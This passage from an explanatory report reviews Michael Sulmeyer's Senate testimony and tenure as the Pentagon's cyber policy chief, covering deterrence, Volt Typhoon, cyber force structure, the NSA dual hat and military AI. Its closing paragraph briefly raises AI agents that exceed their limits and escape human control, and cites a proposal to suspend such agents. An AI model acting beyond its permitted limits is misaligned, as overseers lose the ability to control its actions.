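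Most of the large projects he supervised had also started before he arrived. Cyber Command already had its new budget powers. A joint group from the command and the National Security Agency was preparing to defend the 2024 election, as it had earlier ones. The command and the Defense Intelligence Agency were exploring a pilot project to improve the intelligence that cyber operators need. The department was studying how the services recruit, train and keep cyber personnel, as Congress had required in the 2024 defense act.

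Cyber Command 2.0, the command's effort to rethink how it organizes its forces, was under way by the time of Sulmeyer's hearing. He told the committee that coordinating the plan with the study Congress had ordered would be a top priority. The two overlapped considerably, and without coordination the department could have ended up with separate recommendations from the command and the civilian staff.

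When Lemley asked about his priorities that November, Sulmeyer said he tried to work on problems that only someone at his level could deal with. For him, that meant the future of Cyber Command. He wanted to know what the move to defending forward and the lessons of recent wars meant for its readiness.

This fits closely with Cyber Command 2.0, but Sulmeyer did not name the plan in the interview or describe any decision he had made about it. He spoke of "things we can start to put in place now." He probably advised on a plan that had begun in the command, and represented the civilian side while it took shape. Deciding how to reorganize a military command takes longer than five months, and his successors would have had to carry out much of whatever he recommended.

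He may have had a more direct effect on the budget. The Pentagon normally reviews the services' spending proposals in the fall, so he was probably in office for one round of certification, covering fiscal 2026. The next administration could change those plans before sending them to Congress.

His other goals were more modest. He wanted to make it easier for outsiders to find cyber jobs in government, because the number of ways in was "a little overwhelming." He was trying to work out where artificial intelligence could give cyber operators an advantage, and the department was using it to automate some work. He expected his rank to help partnerships abroad, because other governments were creating senior cyber posts and the officials in them now had a counterpart at the Pentagon. In the Pacific, he said, his office tried to work through the regional US command so that cyber cooperation would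 serve the commander's priorities.

### After the Pentagon

Sulmeyer then took his current posts at CSIS and at Georgetown, where he is a Professor of the Practice. Universities generally give that title to people with long professional experience.

The post he left had no Senate-confirmed holder for the next eight months. Manning ran the office again until March 17, 2025, followed by Laurie Buckhout until September 5 and then Austin Dahmer for less than three weeks, according to the Historical Office. Congress had ensured that the department's senior cyber official would have no other portfolio, but the new post was as prone to vacancies after a change of administration as the old arrangement.

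Katherine Sutton became the second confirmed assistant secretary on September 24, 2025. The Senate had approved her by 51 votes to 47, MeriTalk reported. The vote was much closer than Sulmeyer's, but the Senate confirmed several other nominees along with her, so it may be a poor measure of what senators thought of Sutton herself. She can also use the title Assistant Secretary of War under a September 2025 executive order that allowed the department to call itself the Department of War, though the post's legal name has not changed.

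Sutton's stated priorities include training cyber forces and getting them new tools quickly. She has described plans for a center that would provide on-demand training for particular missions. A second center, the Cyber Innovation Warfare Center, would bring military operators together with the companies that build their software. They would test new ideas there against realistic threats, and the companies would revise their products based on the operators' feedback, according to SIGNAL Media.

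## What he told the Senate about deterrence, cyber forces and AI

Sulmeyer shared his 90-minute confirmation hearing, on July 11, 2024, with the nominee for under secretary of defense for intelligence and security. He had already answered 78 written questions from the Senate Armed Services Committee, some of them formalities. In many of his answers he promised only to review a subject, because nominees speak for an administration and try not to commit to decisions they do not yet have the power to make.

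### Deterrence

Senator Angus King of Maine, who chaired most of the hearing, thought US cyber policy included little deterrence. He said adversaries were sponsoring attacks every day "without much fear of any kind of response" and that the country could not solve the problem by patching alone, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript.

Sulmeyer replied that the department imposed consequences on adversaries largely by defending forward, which meant acting abroad to disrupt and degrade their capabilities. He promised to strengthen that policy. In his written answers he said that cyber operations could help convince adversaries that they would lose more than they gained by attacking, especially if the government combined those operations with nonmilitary measures and worked with allies. He also wanted better defenses.

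In 2018 Sulmeyer had argued that deterrence was the wrong basis for cyber policy, so his answer to King was a change of emphasis, though the policy itself was much the same. King had asked how to make adversaries afraid, and the policy Sulmeyer described can be useful even if they aren't. Wrecking a hacking group's servers deters the government behind it only if the loss outweighs what the attack was worth, and a state that can rebuild cheaply may not care.

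Sulmeyer left some of the committee's written questions about deterrence unanswered. When asked whether the current level of attacks on the country was tolerable, he did not say. The committee also asked whether China was likely to hold back from attacking American infrastructure in a war if the United States was not prepared to respond in kind. He wrote that China probably expected serious consequences for such an attack in peacetime, but that its preparations showed it wanted the option in a conflict. He said he would make sure the country had "a range of options" for responding, but did not say whether they would include attacks on Chinese infrastructure. His answer suggests that he thought deterrence was working in peacetime but might fail in a war.

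King was also worried about attribution, or finding out who carried out an attack. A government that can't do this quickly has trouble threatening attackers. Sulmeyer said that the government had generally managed it, with varying confidence, and then had to decide whether to name the attacker publicly. King asked who Sulmeyer meant by "we" and whether any central office was responsible. Sulmeyer conceded that there were "a lot of cooks in the cyber kitchen," but he thought different kinds of malware needed different experts. King replied that when he heard "all of government," he thought "none of government," because nobody was responsible.

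King pressed Sulmeyer's successor, Katherine Sutton, even harder at her hearing in 2025. "There's no price to pay for our adversaries," he told her, according to DefenseScoop's *Senators press DOD cyber policy nominee to push for deterrence doctrine*. He wanted the government to state publicly that it would respond to cyberattacks, because he thought an unstated deterrent could not work. His objection also applies to Sulmeyer's answer, since the military keeps most of its disruptive operations secret. Revealing them can help the target fix the vulnerability that American operators used.

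Sutton promised to strengthen offensive capabilities, and policy has since moved in that direction. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials previewed a new Pentagon strategy emphasizing offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) explains that the White House decided in August 2026 to let vetted American companies conduct some surveillance of foreign cybercriminals, with written government approval for each operation. Neither step shows that adversaries fear a response more than they did before.

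### Volt Typhoon and "enable and act"

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that began breaking into infrastructure organizations in Guam and on the US mainland in mid-2021. Its targets have included utilities, communications and transportation. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft concluded in 2023, with medium confidence, that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

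The group fits a broader change that Sulmeyer described to Reed, the committee's chairman. He said hackers had historically gone after secrets such as intelligence and intellectual property. He thought the growing threat was to the availability of systems, especially infrastructure, and to the integrity of data, which hackers could delete or alter. He added that the government still had to protect its secrets.

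Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York asked how he would deter a Chinese attack on infrastructure, given that Volt Typhoon did not behave like ordinary spies. Sulmeyer said "we have to enable and act." He used "enable" to mean giving infrastructure owners more precise information about threats, and "act" to mean disrupting the hackers abroad and imposing consequences on them.

Gillibrand asked how he would empower the owners. He mentioned better information sharing and the government's technical advisories, which tell companies how to change their settings. "That does not sound reassuring," she said. She said the Defense Department could act if an adversary were preparing to bomb the subway, but in cyberspace it seemed to offer only guidance and best practices. She asked what would happen if China shut down the power grid, the banks and the water supply.

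Sulmeyer agreed that best practices were not enough. He said Cyber Command would concentrate on acting, trying to disrupt an attack before it happened as well as responding afterward. When Gillibrand asked for details, he said only that he would build the necessary "combat power." To him, this mainly meant keeping skilled people on the hardest targets long enough to master them, so that they would be ready if the order came.

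Gillibrand's criticism was fair to the answer Sulmeyer had just given, but it left out the other half of his policy, acting abroad. That half meets her objection in principle, although he could not show in an open hearing that it would work. The bigger problem is that operations abroad can take down the servers hackers use without removing an intruder who is already inside an American water utility. The utility has to do that, and the Defense Department has limited authority to help at home. Dealing with the intrusions that worried Gillibrand therefore depended a lot on the "enable" half of the policy, which she found so weak.

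He made a better case for enabling when King asked about small defense suppliers. Many of them pay an outside company to run their computers, so the government could protect many suppliers at once by giving those companies threat information. The same approach might work for small utilities, though he did not propose it. In writing, he also supported detecting and removing intruders faster and making infrastructure more resilient. He noted that the department could send cyber forces to help an overwhelmed civilian agency, and that the secretary of defense had a new power to call up reservists for significant cyber incidents.

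Volt Typhoon was still at work in late 2026. Kapko (2026) reported in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that the group has used "Silent Train," a rapidly rotated network of hacked devices, to get into hundreds of infrastructure networks. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that the group built this network after the crackdown and that, according to sources, it had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. Whatever the United States has done to deter these intrusions has not persuaded China to stop. Sulmeyer based his policy on the assumption that hackers would rebuild and the command would have to disrupt them again, but the disruption does not seem to have kept up with Volt Typhoon.

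Later events have only partly supported his view that the threat was shifting from theft to disruption. In late 2026, a series of hacks hit the FBI, the CIA, the Treasury and other agencies. Adam Segal, a cyber policy expert, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026) that some seemed aimed at data theft or other espionage, and that so far none seemed aimed at disruption. He cautioned that investigators were still working out who was responsible.

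### A separate cyber service

The military services assign uniformed operators to Cyber Command for a tour. The committee said the command had never had enough highly skilled people in its most important roles, and that this shortage had become the main argument for a separate cyber service. Reed wanted the services to deliver fully trained people at the start of their tours. He also pointed out that private companies were offering experienced operators very high pay to leave.

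Sulmeyer was more concerned about keeping people than recruiting them, at least in the Army, where cyber was one of the hardest fields for West Point graduates to get into. The military could not match industry pay, he said, but it could stay competitive and make it easier for people to leave for a while and come back. He also thought the services should standardize pay for certain roles. They often used different databases to track personnel, which made it harder to see shortages across the department.

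He was enthusiastic about a civilian cyber reserve, which Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada had championed. During a crisis, people from industry would serve for a few days to two weeks before returning to their jobs. The Army and Cyber Command had begun discussing a pilot. A reserve could bring in rare technical expertise, but it would do little to relieve a shortage of full-time operators.

The committee asked whether the department should keep the special operations model or replace it with a separate cyber service. Under that model, the existing services supply most of the people, while Cyber Command has its own budget and more control over training and equipment. A separate service would recruit, train and promote its own people and supply operators to Cyber Command, as the Army supplies soldiers to other commands. It could set one standard for everyone and promote people for technical skill.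 But creating it would mean moving people out of the existing services during ongoing operations, and those services would still need some cyber specialists of their own.

Sulmeyer did not choose a way to generate cyber forces. He wrote that the department was studying the alternatives and that he did not want to preempt its analysis. He would consider a range of options, "including extending aspects of the U.S. Special Operations Command model." This was the only option he named, and most of the remedies he discussed would have worked within the existing system, so he may have leaned toward keeping it. But he also wrote that evaluating the options would be a priority in the job, and rejecting one as a nominee would have made that evaluation look like a formality.

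In 2026, Congress was still debating whether to create a separate cyber service. A report by two Washington think tanks estimated that one would cost $10 billion and take at least a year to create (Stassis, 2026, *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*). In June, Gillibrand's amendment to create a new service under the Army narrowly failed in committee, but senators advanced separate provisions to examine Cyber Command's role and resources (Novelly, 2026, *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues*).

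Supporters kept arguing for a new service. Lonergan and Montgomery (2026), in *The US military is not organized for cyber war*, argued that people too often treat the proposal as a judgment on Cyber Command's performance. They have a point, because the command can use its people well and still get too few of them from the existing services.

In October 2026 the Pentagon approved cash awards of up to $2,500 for troops who make exceptional technical contributions to cyber operations, according to *Colby approves Pentagon policy for ‘cyber operations-peculiar’ monetary awards* (Harper, 2026). The awards are in the spirit of what Sulmeyer told the Senate about retention, but they are small compared with what private companies pay.

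### The dual hat

Sulmeyer was much clearer about the dual hat, the arrangement in which one person leads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. "I support maintaining the Dual Hat leadership arrangement," he told the Senate Armed Services Committee. He said it had been integral to their success in defending elections, protecting the government's most sensitive systems and helping defense companies with security. He also said that ending it would put important work at both organizations at risk.

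This was also the administration's position. The secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the director of national intelligence had told Congress in May 2023 that they wanted to keep the arrangement. Sulmeyer was unlikely to contradict them at a confirmation hearing, but he had also advised Nakasone, who held both jobs, so there is no particular reason to doubt he meant what he said.

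The best argument for splitting the jobs is that the two organizations can have conflicting goals for the same foreign network. The agency aims to collect intelligence from it secretly for years, while the command may aim to disrupt it, which can reveal the intrusion and end the collection. A single leader settles that conflict alone, and officials outside may never hear the losing side's case. Running either organization is also a very large job. And a command that can always borrow the agency's tools has less reason to build its own.

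The committee asked how the department kept either mission from taking resources from the other, and noted that the command had depended heavily on the agency for technology and tactics. Sulmeyer answered that written agreements kept the roles and money of the command and the agency separate. He also thought the command's new budget and purchasing powers would help it develop its own tools.

Those are reasonable answers about resources, but they do not address the conflict over foreign networks. Agreements between two organizations are a weak check if the same person runs both. But separate leaders would have to take disagreements to the secretary of defense or the director of national intelligence, and an opportunity in a foreign network might disappear while they argued. For someone who wants the military to act quickly and often, as Sulmeyer did, this is a strong reason to keep one leader.

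The arrangement was still in place in January 2026. The NSA has since planned a major overhaul with five mission centers, expected to start in October, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*. The new centers alone would not settle whether the agency's director should also run Cyber Command.

### Artificial intelligence

In his 2018 article on military AI, Sulmeyer had mostly discussed defense. In 2024 he told the committee that AI could also help with offense. It could improve "vulnerability research," the search for flaws in software, and "access development," the work of getting into a target's network. It could also speed up many parts of a cyber operation and increase their scale. Adversaries could use AI in the same ways, so he wanted the department to treat it as a subject for intelligence and protection too.

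Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa asked what role AI was playing in the war in Ukraine. Sulmeyer answered by describing two earlier attacks on Ukraine's power supply. In 2015 hackers turned off the power "through a manual effort," he said, but the code they used the next year was much more automated. He saw generative AI as the next step toward automation.

The difference matters because people can attack only so many systems by hand at once, while software can repeat the same steps on many. But his example was about automation rather than AI. Ordinary code follows the steps its programmers wrote and may fail if the target is not what they expected. An AI system might be able to adapt, which would be a larger change than the one between 2015 and 2016. He also said little about the use of AI in the current war, which was what Ernst had asked about.

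Rosen asked Sulmeyer how he would balance the opportunities of AI with its ethical use. He said the United States had an advantage in its professional military, which trusts even very junior people with serious responsibilities. It could use AI to empower them and "keep the human in the loop," meaning a person would remain part of the decision. He said adversaries would use AI differently because he did not think they trusted their militaries in the same way.

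Sulmeyer gave no evidence about how adversaries regard their own forces, and the effect of distrust isn't obvious. A government that doesn't trust its officers might hand decisions to machines, but it might just as easily distrust machines whose behavior it can't predict and keep every important decision with a few people at the top.

The American half of the argument has a different problem. Trust in soldiers makes a government willing to leave decisions to them, but the pressure to remove people from those decisions comes mostly from the need for speed. If an attack spreads through a network in seconds, even an excellent operator may be too slow to approve each countermeasure, and one who has to approve hundreds an hour may stop checking them properly. Sulmeyer also did not address privacy, civil liberties or bias, which Rosen had mentioned in her question.

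In September 2026, Baldoni proposed a compromise in which governments would decide in advance which defensive steps an AI system could take by itself, such as blocking a connection or isolating a computer. Entering a network in another country would still require government authorization. People would remain in charge, but they would mostly set limits beforehand rather than approve each action.

The US military seems to be moving toward more automation. Cyber Command asked for $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027. It says in its budget documents that it needs to respond to threats "faster than human operators alone can achieve" (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). An Army task force has "mapped out" an entire network defense team of AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of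 steps on their own (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). Both plans leave people with less of the routine work, but neither necessarily removes them from important decisions.

Sulmeyer was right about vulnerability research. Segal told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI now finds software flaws much faster, and that attackers can turn them into working attacks faster and on a larger scale. Defenders have benefited too, but companies that hurried to patch the flaws caused some of the outages of November 2026. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, a cyber defense commander, warned that decades of delayed maintenance had left the Pentagon's networks in "potential peril" (Lawrence, 2026).

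In his November 2024 interview with Stanford Law School, Sulmeyer praised President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI for giving the whole government common goals. He said people in a new field often have to work without such guidance. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day Sulmeyer left office. Lemley asked whether he was losing staff to AI companies. Sulmeyer acknowledged that national security officials were moving to them, but he saw an advantage in the companies having people who understood the government.

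These remarks are all about how the military and its adversaries might use AI. In the hearing, the written answers and the interview, Sulmeyer did not discuss the possibility of people losing control of an AI system, and nobody asked him about it directly. He may have addressed it elsewhere. The subject has since become part of cyber policy. Baldoni described recent breaches involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as an early warning, and wanted the companies that host AI agents to be authorized in advance to suspend any agent that exceeds its limits.
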